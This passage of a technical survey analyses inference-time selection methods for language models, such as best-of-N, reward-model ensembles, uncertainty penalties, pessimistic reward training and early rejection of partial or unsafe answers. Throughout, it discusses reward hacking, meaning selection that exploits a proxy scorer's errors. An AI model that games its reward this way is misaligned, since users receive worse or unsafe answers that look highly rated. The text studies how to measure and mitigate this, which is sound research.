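In the top-fraction bound, N appears only in the 1/N term, so drawing more answers never worsens the guarantee. Sriraman and Block conclude that the rule "provably eliminates reward-hacking", which overstates the theorem. For the scorer that is wrong about the top 2%, with M = 50 and 10 draws, the rule is best-of-10 and the average true reward is 0.73. As N grows, the rule's choices concentrate in the top 2%, and the true reward falls to zero. This is consistent with the theorem because M · ε_pw is about 2 here, and a win rate cannot fall by more than 1. As with pessimism, more computation is safe only if the strictness suits the scorer. Sriraman and Block say that M still needs tuning, and they expect best-of-N to remain the main method where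 an operator doesn't need a guarantee that holds as N grows.

The theorems also extend to win rates against a different model, as in benchmarks that compare answers with GPT-4's. The bounds then grow by a factor of L, the largest ratio of the other model's density to the reference model's. L could be large enough to make the bounds useless in practice, because a strong model may often write long answers that a weaker one would almost never produce. The 1/N term also becomes √(M/N), so with M = 8, reducing it to 0.1 takes 800 draws instead of 10.

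Sriraman and Block report no experiments, and Carey's tests did not involve language models, so the two papers offer only theoretical support for using the rule with a reward model.

### The top eighth against best-of-15

Best-of-15 and the top eighth have the same mean quantile, so they have the same win rate by proxy score. They reach it with different distributions:

| | Best-of-15 | Top eighth |
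|---|---|---|
| Mean quantile | 0.9375 | 0.9375 |
| KL divergence | 1.77 | 2.08 |
| Total variation | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Average density ratio of selected answers | 7.8 | 8 |
| Largest density ratio | 15 | 8 |
| Share of selected answers from the top 1% | 14% | 8% |
| Share from below the top eighth | 13% | 0% |

The KL of the top-fraction rule is log M, since every answer it returns has a density ratio of M. Best-of-15 is closer to the reference model than the top-eighth rule when measured by KL, but farther from it when measured by the largest density ratio. The two rules have nearly the same average density ratio, which Huang and colleagues call coverage.

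Which rule is better depends on which of these distances predicts harm. For rare harms that could be anywhere in the reference model's distribution, the relevant distance is the largest ratio. If one in 1,000 of the reference model's answers is harmful, best-of-15 returns a harmful answer at most 1.5% of the time, and choosing at random from the top eighth does so at most 0.8% of the time. Limiting only the KL protects much less, because a rule with a KL of 1.77 could raise the harmful share to 35% by putting most of its change into those few answers.

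The comparison also depends on where the scorer makes its mistakes. When the scorer is wrong about the top 2%, choosing at random from the top eighth gives an average true reward of 0.78, compared with 0.68 for best-of-15. The top-fraction rule peaks at 0.80, with M = 5, while best-of-N peaks at 0.74 and pessimism at 0.77. This example favors the top-fraction rule because all the errors are at the very top and the rule treats all answers above the cutoff alike. If the misjudged answers instead lie between the 87.5th and 90th percentiles, choosing from the top eighth returns one of them 20% of the time, compared with only 7% for best-of-15. An operator who trusts the scorer to distinguish good answers from excellent ones therefore has a reason to prefer best-of-N.

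### Whether best-of-N is suboptimal

Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-N can lose more average true reward than necessary, given a scorer with small squared error. Sriraman and Block proved that it is nearly optimal for win rate, given a scorer with small pairwise error. The theorems are compatible because they use different measures of performance and scorer error. Sriraman and Block nevertheless call the earlier result an artifact of its assumptions, so the dispute is about which assumptions fit practice.

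Their argument is based on how developers obtain and use reward models. Labellers supply comparisons, and benchmarks for open-ended tasks usually report win rates. Comparisons also provide little information about the size of large reward gaps. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers prefer the better answer 99.3% of the time when the gap is 5 points and 99.995% when it is 10, so telling these gaps apart takes hundreds of comparisons. The amount of data needed to learn numerical rewards can grow exponentially with the largest reward. It is therefore a strong assumption that a reward model trained on comparisons has a small squared error.

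They also prove that, when win rate is the goal, pessimism's regret can be arbitrarily many times that of the top-fraction rule, even with each at its best setting. They read the experiments by Huang and colleagues as mostly favoring tuned best-of-N, although Huang and colleagues claim only rough equality.

The argument for using average reward is that win rate ignores how bad a losing answer is. Suppose an answer's true reward equals its score quantile, except that one answer in 1,000 is a disaster worth −1,000, and the scorer ranks these disasters highest. The pairwise error is only 0.002. Choosing at random from the top fifth raises the true win rate from 0.50 to 0.90, but it also raises the share of disasters from 0.1% to 0.5%, and the average true reward falls from −0.5 to −4.1. Making each disaster ten times worse would leave the win rate unchanged. The scorer's squared error is about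 1,000, which would be a clear warning sign under the theory of Huang and colleagues.

Sriraman and Block acknowledge part of this. They explain that the earlier lower bounds rely on a small set of answers with extreme rewards, which hardly affects win rate, and that this is why best-of-N can be optimal by their measure. They also prove that a small pairwise error and good coverage don't limit the regret in average reward, which can be made as large as one likes. (Their example does this by stretching the reward scale. As a share of the largest reward, the regret it guarantees stays small.)

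A low error on one measure doesn't guarantee a low error on the other. Rescaling a perfect scorer raises its squared error without changing how it orders the answers. Conversely, if the true rewards in a group of answers differ by less than 0.005, a scorer that randomly adds or subtracts 0.01 has a tiny squared error but puts a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. That would reduce the win rate within the group, though users probably wouldn't notice the difference.

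When answers are simply right or wrong, win rate and average reward agree, so the choice between them doesn't matter in practice. For other uses, an operator would need to know how much bad answers vary in severity. Win rate is a reasonable goal for an assistant that drafts birthday messages, because its worst answer is probably not much worse than a mediocre one. But when an assistant answers questions about drug doses, a single dangerous answer can outweigh many slightly better ones.

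Ordinary preference data cannot settle this, because a comparison records which answer lost but not how bad it was. The operator would need experts to grade how severe the errors are in answers that each rule selects at its intended strictness. If only 0.5% of selected answers are dangerous, the experts must grade about 600 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. With these grades, the operator could tune best-of-N, the top-fraction rule and pessimism on one set of prompts, then compare them on another by both win rate and average graded reward. If the same rule leads on both measures, the choice of measure doesn't matter for that use. If different rules lead, the operator can see from the grades how much harm the rule with the higher win rate would add.

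## Correcting the score before applying the criterion

Best-of-N, pessimism and the top-fraction rule all take the proxy reward as given and differ in how hard they select on it. An operator can also keep best-of-N and lower the scores that deserve less trust:

adjusted score = proxy reward − penalty

Suppose the penalty is always large enough that no answer's adjusted score exceeds its true reward. Then, in any batch:

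true reward of the selected answer ≥ its adjusted score ≥ adjusted score of the best answer

Best-of-N therefore loses at most the amount by which the adjusted score falls below the true reward of the best answer in the batch, however large the scorer's original errors were. The penalty must be large for overrated answers and small for excellent ones. The true rewards needed to distinguish them are unavailable, so each method below uses a substitute.

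### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and treats their disagreement as a sign of error. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining k scores r₁ to r_k:

- Mean: (r₁ + … + r_k)/k
- Minimum: the lowest of the k scores
- Variance-penalized: mean − λ · variance of the k scores

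The table applies them to three invented answers, with λ = 0.5.

| | Five scores | True reward | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Q | 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 4.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| R | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

One of the five scorers badly overrates Q, so the mean picks Q over P, while the other two rules pick P. All five scorers overrate R, so every rule picks R when it is in the batch.

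Coste and colleagues used the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold scorer and answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They trained five 44-million-parameter proxy scorers on the same comparisons, varying only the random seed, which changed the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. They then ran best-of-N with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With clean labels, all three rules ended with a gold score up to about 30% higher than the average single scorer's. With 25% of the labels flipped at random, the gain was up to about 75%. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization in either case, but the mean overoptimized with noisy labels. Four or five scorers gave most of the benefit.

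These gains were measured at the largest N, 12,500. A single scorer with a well-chosen N would do at least as well as it does there, so the benefit over a well-tuned single scorer is probably smaller. An ensemble of five also requires training five scorers and scoring every answer five times.

Each scorer can have a different offset on each prompt, which matters when scores are combined but not in ordinary best-of-N. If one scorer's scores are all ten points lower than the others', the minimum is always that scorer's score. The offsets also distort the variance, though they don't affect which answer has the highest mean. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

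### Why ensemble members share mistakes

Write each member's score as the true reward plus a shared error b and an individual error eᵢ:

rᵢ(y) = true reward(y) + b(y) + eᵢ(y)

Averaging shrinks the individual errors but leaves the shared error b unchanged. The variance across members doesn't depend on b, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change their spread. A penalty on disagreement therefore can't detect the shared error.

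In the earlier case, where true reward and error are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-16 with one scorer gives an average true reward of 1.25. Selecting by the mean of five scorers raises this to 1.61 if their errors are independent. If half of the error variance is shared, five scorers give 1.40, and adding more can't raise the average above 1.44. If the whole error is shared, adding scorers has no effect on the average.

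Ensemble members trained on the same comparisons share any mistakes in the labels. If labellers tend to prefer confident answers, every member learns to reward confidence. The members lack data on the same kinds of answers, and similar networks may extrapolate to those answers in similar ways. Members built on the same pretrained language model also share its representation of text.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured the effect of pretraining. They pretrained T5 language models from scratch with five random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times per task. The resulting scorers had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. Yet two scorers with different pretraining seeds chose a different best-of-16 answer more than half the time, on both summaries and dialogue. For summaries of Reddit posts, with 3-billion-parameter scorers, best-of-N achieved these win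 rates against unselected answers:

| Scorer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single scorer | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

The judge was a larger T5 scorer trained on the same comparisons as the scorers being tested, so it may have shared some of their errors. A PaLM 2 model that had not seen those comparisons also preferred the ensembles to single scorers, and on summaries it preferred the ensemble with varied pretraining. On dialogue, its judgments showed no significant difference between the types of ensemble. The choice between mean, median and more cautious rules made little difference, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

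Eisenstein and colleagues also found five features that every member of an ensemble rewarded too much. After reinforcement learning against a dialogue ensemble, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source, but when the scorers rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Reinforcement learning moved the models much farther than best-of-64 would, so these examples show that shared errors exist but not how much they affect ordinary selection.

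Coste and colleagues were more optimistic, probably in part because the errors in their labels were random flips. Unlike human labellers, who can make the same mistake repeatedly, random flips don't favor any particular kind of answer.

Later work has tried to reduce the memory and computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that share one network and differ only in their output layers, ensembles that add small trainable adapters to a common model, and a method that averages the parameters of several reward models into one. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that even adapters add memory and computation, and argues for estimating uncertainty from a single reward model. Ensemble members that share more of the network need fewer resources but are more likely to make the same mistakes.

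### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* estimates uncertainty from one reward model. It reverses a technique from reinforcement learning in which a system gets a bonus for exploring situations it predicts badly. Here, bad prediction lowers the score. The method works as follows:

1. Take the reward model's internal representation of an answer after its tenth layer, T(x, y).
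2. Train a smaller network, P(x, y), to predict this representation on typical answers from the reference model.
3. When selecting, measure the prediction error for each candidate and subtract it from the score.

The adjusted score is:

r(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

The prediction error should be small for answers like those in step 2 and large for unusual ones. Training requires prompts and generated answers but no labels, and the experiments used at most 5,000 examples. At test time, computing the penalty takes about as much work as scoring the answer.

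The correction works less well when the predictor is too accurate. The versions that reproduced the representation most accurately, with an error of 0.127, reached 78% to 80% accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512, while simpler versions with about twice the error reached 81% to 82%. According to the paper, this is because an accurate predictor also predicts unfamiliar answers well. Using a random network's representation instead of the reward model's, as the original exploration technique does, worked much worse.

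The main experiment used answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and scores from the OASST reward model. The researchers trained the predictor only on GSM8K but also tested it on MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the peak accuracy, then the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
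| Score and penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

The paper reports a 15.5% gain on GSM8K, which is the relative improvement of the new method's peak accuracy over the old method's accuracy at N = 512. The new method's peak is 3.3 percentage points higher than the old method's peak, and its accuracy at N = 512 is 9.6 points higher.

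Using the penalty alone means choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model's score. Adding the score to the penalty made results worse on the two harder benchmarks and slightly better on GSM8K.

Part of the gain seems to come from formatting. The prompts asked for the final number after a set marker, and the paper's examples of overrated answers often omit that marker. The penalty moved one wrong answer without the marker from first of 1,000 by score to 996th, and it raised a short correct answer to another problem from 976th to first. Simply discarding answers without the marker might have achieved some of the same improvement.

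### The linear-Gaussian result

*From Curiosity to Caution* also proves that the penalty helps in a simplified model. Each answer is a vector drawn from a normal distribution. Some directions of the vector are familiar and the rest are unfamiliar. True reward is a linear function of the familiar directions only. The scorer weights those correctly but also gives weight to unfamiliar directions, which have no effect on quality. (The proof also needs the familiar and unfamiliar parts to be independent, although the theorem doesn't state this.)

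If ρ is the standard deviation of the scorer's error divided by that of the true reward, ordinary best-of-N earns this share of what a perfect scorer would earn:

1 / √(1 + ρ²)

The share lost is 71% when ρ = 1, whatever the value of N. If the score is reduced by λ times the length of the answer's unfamiliar part, and λ is large enough to cancel any overrating, the loss is at most λ times the average of that length. This limit doesn't depend on N, while the reward from a perfect scorer keeps growing, so the share lost tends to zero as N increases.

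With one unfamiliar direction, the penalty cancels overrating exactly and doubles underrating, so about half the candidates receive their true reward as their score. At N = 16 and ρ = 1, the average true reward is at least 1.40, compared with 1.25 for ordinary best-of-N.

With 100 equally variable unfamiliar directions and the same ρ, the result reverses because the unfamiliar part has nearly the same length in every answer, about 10 with a standard deviation of 0.7. The penalty can no longer separate overrated from underrated answers and mostly adds noise, which lowers the average true reward at N = 16 to about 1.12. The theorem is correct in the limit, but it guarantees an improvement over ordinary best-of-N only once N reaches roughly e⁵⁸⁰, far beyond any batch size used in practice.

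### Staying close to the other candidates

Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, use the other candidates in the batch as the standard of what is typical. Their method adds a bonus for similarity, which has the same effect as a penalty for distance:

r(x, y) + β · (average similarity of y to the N answers in the batch)

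At β = 0, the rule is best-of-N. As β grows, it approaches minimum Bayes risk decoding, which doesn't use the score and returns the answer most similar to the others. Jinnai and colleagues measure similarity by the cosine between sentence embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of a text.

Jinnai and colleagues prove that the answer with the highest average similarity to the batch is also the closest to it in Wasserstein distance. This distance measures how far the batch's answers are from the selected one on average, with similar answers counted as close. KL divergence ignores similarity, so it treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as different answers. A KL penalty on individual answers would subtract β times −log π_ref(y | x) from the score. For 128 answers to one prompt, the KL values ranged from 627 to 5,870, so even with a small β the penalty could outweigh the score.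 Jinnai and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not improve on best-of-N in most cases.

The experiments with the similarity bonus used general instructions from AlpacaFarm and separate sets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, with up to 128 answers per prompt. They used three proxy scorers and a stronger reward model, Eurus, as the gold scorer. The rank correlation between proxy and gold scores on AlpacaFarm was only 0.32 to 0.40. In most settings, the method had a higher gold score than both best-of-N and minimum Bayes risk decoding, despite a lower proxy reward than best-of-N.

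The method needs some gold scores to set β. Jinnai and colleagues tuned it on 1,000 prompts per dataset, though in a later check, about 10 were enough to beat best-of-N. With the OASST scorer, they chose a β of 20 on all three datasets. This was the largest value they tried, so a larger one might have worked better.

With cosine similarity, computing every answer's average similarity to the batch takes work proportional to N. If every embedding has length 1, this average equals the dot product of the answer's embedding with the batch's average embedding. *From Curiosity to Caution* calls the method impractical because comparing every pair of answers takes work that grows with N², but this objection doesn't apply to cosine similarity.

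### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, change the scorer itself. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it to minimize:

(average score of best-of-N answers − average score of reference answers) + β · (loss on the human comparisons)

In each round, best-of-N uses the current scorer to select answers. Training then lowers their scores relative to ordinary answers, unless that would contradict the comparison data. An answer that scores highly without support from the data therefore loses its advantage. Here a larger β makes the scorer less pessimistic.

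The adjusted score is the fine-tuned model's output, so selection takes the same amount of compute as before. Training needs no new labels, but it requires generating and scoring a batch of answers for each prompt.

Xu and colleagues tested PET on summaries of Reddit posts, with models of about a billion parameters. They used a larger language model to judge how often the selected summary beat a human-written one.

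| | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scorer | 28.4% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 34.2% |
| PET scorer | 38.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% | 36.8% |

PET improved the win rate at every N, though its lead over the ordinary scorer narrowed from 9.8 points at N = 16 to 2.6 at N = 128. The ordinary scorer's win rate never fell as N increased, so the experiment didn't test whether PET prevents a decline under best-of-N.

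Reinforcement learning gave a more direct test. Without a KL penalty, training against the ordinary scorer produced a model with a win rate of only 7.2%, while training against the PET scorer produced one with a win rate of 40.8% and a KL of 114 from the reference model. With a KL penalty, the model trained against the ordinary scorer reached 40.2% at a KL of 9.2. A model can therefore move far from the reference model and still write good summaries, although the extra distance brought little benefit here.

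The accompanying theorem states that PET does nearly as well as best-of-N with any other scorer, provided the comparisons cover the answers that scorer would select. The shortfall shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. However, the bound on the shortfall contains a factor of (1 + e^R)² for rewards between −R and R, which is about 22,000 at R = 5.

### When unfamiliar answers are the good ones

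The caution penalty and the similarity bonus both assume that the scorer misjudges unusual answers more than typical ones. The assumption has some support. Gao and colleagues attributed overoptimization mainly to answers unlike the scorer's training data, and the caution penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. But an answer can also be rare because it is better than the others.

Suppose 19 of 20 answers to a mathematics problem make the same mistake. Let the similarity be 1 between answers that reach the same conclusion and 0.8 otherwise. The correct answer has an average similarity of 0.81, and each wrong one has 0.99. At β = 20, the wrong answers gain 3.6 points on the correct one. If the scorer had rated the correct answer three points higher, ordinary best-of-N would have returned it, but the correction makes the system return a wrong one. The caution penalty has the same weakness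 if the correct solution uses an unusual method. PET can also lower the score of an excellent answer if nothing like it appears in the comparisons.

The assumption can also fail for common answers. Suppose a user states a popular misconception, most of the reference model's answers agree with it, and the scorer rewards agreement. These answers are typical, so they receive a small caution penalty and a large similarity bonus. If the labellers also preferred agreement, the members of an ensemble will give these answers similarly high scores, and the comparisons will stop PET from lowering those scores. At β = 20 in the batch of 20, the misconception would beat the correct answer even if the scorer rated the correct answer slightly higher.

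Which answers count as familiar also depends on the training data. The caution predictor is trained on the reference model's answers, while the reward model was trained on its own set of comparisons. If the reference model often writes in a style missing from those comparisons, the predictor treats the style as familiar even though the reward model was not trained to score it. *From Curiosity to Caution* suggests training the predictor on the prompts used to train the reward model, which would help with unfamiliar topics but not necessarily with unfamiliar styles.

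An operator can test the assumption on a few prompts whose answers have known true rewards, by checking that among the highest-scoring answers to each prompt, the penalty is larger for the bad ones than for the good ones. The operator should also try the score alone and the penalty alone. The test should be repeated when the type of prompt changes, since the best choice on GSM8K was not the best on the harder benchmarks.

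## Rejecting unfinished answers

Best-of-64 discards more than 98% of the text it generates if the answers have similar lengths. A system that could detect a poor answer from its opening could stop generating it and use the computation elsewhere. It could drop the weakest partial answers from a batch, or build one answer piece by piece and redraw any piece that fails a test.

### What a partial score must predict

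To reject an unfinished answer, the system needs a score that predicts how good the finished answer will be. The value function expresses this requirement formally:

V(x, y_≤t) = average of r(x, y) over the reference model's possible endings

Here y_≤t is the first t tokens of the answer. Reward models usually learn from comparisons of complete answers, so an unfinished answer is unlike their training data. For example, an answer that opens with several caveats might score badly before it reaches its useful part.

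The score of an unfinished answer can still help predict its final score. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to steal money from a bank account. An answer that opened with a refusal scored 2.92 partway through and 8.19 at the end, while one that began to describe hackers' methods scored −1.88 and then −0.50. Partial and final scores were also positively correlated in a sample of 100 prompts.

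Other studies disagree on how well the reward for an unfinished answer correlates with the reward for the finished one. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* reports a strong correlation when the text stops at the end of a complete phrase. *TreeBoN* (2024) found little correlation for answers longer than 128 tokens when it scored them at a third of their length, even at the end of a complete phrase. The first paper limited its answers to 128 tokens, so its result may not hold for longer ones.

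Madhow and colleagues show that sampling step by step from the KL-regularized target requires predicting a "soft" value instead of the average reward. The soft value is β times the logarithm of the average of e^(r/β). Suppose one opening always leads to a reward of 0.7, while another leads to 1 or 0 with equal probability. Their average rewards are 0.7 and 0.5, but at β = 0.2 their soft values are 0.70 and 0.86, so the target distribution favors the riskier opening.

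### Speculative rejection

Speculative rejection, the method of Sun and colleagues, imitates best-of-N with a very large N on a single GPU. The memory an answer needs grows with its length, so a GPU can hold many more short openings than finished answers. The method works as follows:

1. Start more answers than the GPU could hold if all of them were finished.
2. When memory is nearly full, score every partial answer with the reward model.
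3. Drop the lowest-scoring share α and continue the rest.
4. Repeat until the remaining answers are finished, then return the one with the highest score.

A partial answer survives a round if:

r(x, y_≤t) ≥ the α-quantile of the scores in the current batch

The cutoff is relative to the batch, so a prompt's score offset has no effect. With α = 0, the method is ordinary best-of-N.

Suppose the GPU has room for 120 finished answers and the system starts 3,840. Memory fills when each answer has reached 1/32 of its full length. With α = 0.5, the system drops half of the answers, which lets the others double in length, and repeats this until 120 are complete. It generates as much text as 420 full answers, 89% less than best-of-3,840. However, the first and largest cut comes when only 3% of each answer has been written and the scores are probably least reliable.

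Sun and colleagues scored 1,000 partial answers to one prompt after 256 tokens. Stopping every answer that then scored below the eventual winner would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens without losing the winner. That cutoff is known only once every answer is finished, so the algorithm uses a quantile of the partial scores instead.

In tests on AlpacaFarm prompts with Llama-3-8B, best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match the proxy reward that speculative rejection reached on one GPU, with similar waiting times. The table shows the selected answers' win rates against those from best-of-120, as judged by GPT-4-Turbo.

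| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-480 | 61.3% | 58.9% | 50.5% |
| Best-of-3,840 | 76.1% | 59.2% | 53.4% |
| Speculative rejection, α = 0.5 | 69.4% | 73.6% | 55.5% |

Speculative rejection did worse than best-of-3,840 with Mistral-7B but beat it by 14 points with Llama-3-8B. A method that only imitates best-of-N should not have so large a lead. The lead may be partly noise, since the paper reports no error bars, or early checks may remove some answers that the reward model would overrate once they were finished. The benefit was smaller for the instruction-trained model, whose shorter answers allowed fewer rounds of rejection.

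The system returns one of the N answers it started, so no answer becomes more than N times as likely, just as in best-of-N. But an N of several thousand now fits on one GPU, so it also takes less compute to go past the hacking threshold.

### Resampling a segment until it passes

*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* calls its method CARDS. It builds one answer from short segments and tests each before continuing. To decide where a segment ends, it uses the entropy of the next token, a measure of the model's uncertainty:

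H = −Σ_v π_ref(v | x, y_≤t) · log π_ref(v | x, y_≤t)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens v. Uncertainty about the next token tends to be low in the middle of a phrase and higher at the start of a new one, so the segment ends when H exceeds a fixed level. A limit of about 32 tokens prevents very long segments.

The reward model then scores the whole answer so far, including the new segment. The system accepts the segment with probability:

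min{1, e^((r(x, y_≤t) − τ(t))/β)}, where τ(t) = r₀ + (t/n) · (r* − r₀)

Here r* is the desired final score and n is the maximum length. In the experiments, r₀ was halfway between r* and the score of the prompt alone. If the system rejects a segment, it draws another from the same point.

If r* is 8.5, the prompt scores 2.5 and β is 0.7, the threshold starts at 5.5 and reaches 7.0 halfway through. At that point, the system always accepts a segment that brings the score to 7.0 or more, and has a 37% chance of accepting one that brings it to 6.3. Like a fixed threshold on finished answers, a fixed r* can be too strict for some prompts and too lax for others.

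The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10.

| | Minutes per 100 answers | Proxy reward | GPT-4 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | – | 5.05 | 7.05 |
| Best-of-20 | 236.7 | 7.61 | 7.45 |
| Rejection of whole answers | 176.4 | 7.19 | 7.49 |
| CARDS | 48.4 | 12.49 | 7.65 |

With a Llama model of the same size, CARDS reduced the time from 234.7 minutes with best-of-20 to 75.8 minutes and raised the rating from 5.80 to 6.28.

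The figures imply about 55 milliseconds per model call, so best-of-20 apparently generated its answers one after another. Running them in parallel would have shortened the wait considerably and reduced the time savings. CARDS is harder to run in parallel because segments in different answers end at different times. In batches of four, its language-model calls per answer rose from 568 to 927, and its proxy reward fell from 12.2 to 9.7.

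CARDS also raised the proxy reward by 4.9 points over best-of-20 but the GPT-4 rating by only 0.2. Most of the extra proxy reward made little difference to the GPT-4 rating, but this is not overoptimization in the strict sense because the rating still improved. The paper acknowledges that the method depends on the reward model's accuracy and can lead to reward hacking on unfamiliar text. CARDS remains a standard comparison for newer methods, including the one in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026).

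### Accepting or redrawing a reasoning step

A mistake early in a mathematical solution can mislead everything that follows, so rejecting it immediately could improve accuracy as well as save computation. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, train a language model to make this decision about its own work. Their method, Self-Step Rejection (SSR), adds a small trainable adapter to the reference model. With the adapter off, the model generates a step of up to 2,048 tokens. With the adapter on, the same model scores that step. The system accepts the step if:

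score(x, previous steps, new step) ≥ η

When the method rejects a step, it draws another from the same point. After eight failed attempts at one position, it keeps the highest-scoring one. After 12 rejections on one problem, it accepts every later step without checking it.

The training labels come from recoverability, the probability that the reference model will reach the correct answer from a given point. The effect of a single step is hard to measure. In one solution, recoverability fell from 0.89 to 0.19, but Xiong and colleagues could not distinguish the drop at any individual step from noise. Detecting a typical change of 0.05 would take about 1,600 sampled completions from the point before the step and another 1,600 from the point after it.

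The training procedure therefore bases its labels on accumulated damage. It labels a step as a rejection if it is the first at which recoverability is clearly below 70% of its starting value. Earlier steps clearly above this level count as acceptances, and later steps get no label, because a sound step can follow a bad one. Labelling every step below the level as a rejection instead reduced accuracy with the Qwen model from 64.6% to 57.1%. A final stage of training rewards decisions that lead to correct answers.

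The table shows average accuracy on five sets of contest mathematics problems. The figures in brackets show how many tokens were generated, relative to a single answer. LATTS, an earlier method, uses a separate verifier to reject steps.

| | Qwen3-14B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 54.5% (1.00) | 25.1% (1.00) | 56.7% (1.00) |
| Random rejection of steps | 54.5% (1.14) | 20.9% (1.26) | 60.3% (1.14) |
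| LATTS | 56.2% (1.14) | 24.8% (1.12) | 56.3% (1.11) |
| SSR | 64.6% (1.21) | 30.5% (1.40) | 66.8% (1.28) |
| Best-of-8 with a reward model | 61.3% (8.11) | 32.5% (8.06) | 67.7% (7.34) |
| Majority vote of eight answers | 62.4% (8.11) | 30.2% (8.06) | 70.6% (7.34) |

SSR came close to best-of-8 with about a sixth of the tokens, and beat best-of-8 with Qwen3-14B. LATTS did about as well as a single answer, so rejecting steps helps only if the scorer can tell good steps from bad ones at the same point in a solution. A full evaluation of Qwen3-14B took 1.26 hours with SSR, 1.09 hours with single answers and 8.81 hours with the majority vote.

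SSR saves tokens because most steps need no replacement. Among 27 alternative steps from one point in a solution, the median recoverability was 0.94, and only two steps were at 0.5 or below. With Qwen3-14B, SSR rejected 21% of the steps it sampled.

Preparing the adapter took about 200 hours on a GPU server for each model. It also required problems with known answers. For open-ended requests, the training labels would have to come from a proxy reward, and the adapter could learn that reward's errors.

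### Filtering tokens for safety

A safety filter can reject single tokens. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, define V as the probability that the finished answer will be safe, and accept a token only if:

V(x, y_≤t) ≥ c

At each position, the system draws several candidate tokens and uses the first that passes, or the one with the highest value if none does. Every token still comes from the reference model, whereas some methods take replacements from another model. If the values are exact, the filter never makes a safe answer less likely on any prompt.

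The main aim is to avoid unnecessary interventions, which are changes to answers that would have been safe anyway. Such changes can make an answer less helpful or less coherent, and a safety score would not register the loss. With exact values, the share of safe answers that the filter changes is at most:

c/(1 − c) × average of (1 − p)/p

Here p is the reference model's probability of answering a prompt safely, and the average is over the prompts that produced safe answers. To see where the bound comes from, suppose the model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are safe, and c is 0.3. Among answers whose value drops below 0.3 at some point, fewer than 30% end safely, so the filter stops fewer than three safe answers for every seven unsafe ones. There are only 100 unsafe answers, so it can stop at most 43 safe ones, or 4.8% of the 900. At c = 0.5 the limit is 11%, and at c = 0.8 it is 44%.

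In practice, a small neural network estimates V from the language model's internal state, and its errors invalidate this bound. Einbinder and colleagues therefore use conformal risk control to choose c, calibrating it on a separate set of safe answers. The operator sets a target, such as changing at most 5% of safe answers, and in their tests the measured rate stayed close to the target.

The operator can therefore choose how much to reduce unnecessary interventions, at the expense of some safety. The main comparison with CARDS and two other methods measures similarity to the reference model's answers, so it doesn't give a single percentage for the reduction. The other methods intervened more often and made safe answers less similar to the reference model's and less helpful, while the filter caused no significant decline.

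The table shows the share of harmless answers on three sets of prompts. Controlled decoding makes tokens with higher values more likely but does not exclude any.

| | No intervention | Controlled decoding | Value filter | Filter's target for changed safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 65% |

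These safety gains came at settings that allow the filter to change about half or more of the safe answers, although a single rejected token counts as a change. They don't show how much safety the filter adds at a target of 5%. The same Llama model supplied the safety labels for training and judged the final answers, so the evaluation could miss any type of harm that this model fails to detect.

### How rejection errors accumulate

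More checks give a good answer more chances to fail one. Suppose an answer has ten steps, and each check wrongly rejects a good continuation 5% of the time, independently of the others. A fully good answer then passes every check without a rejection with probability:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

With 63 steps, the probability is only 4%.

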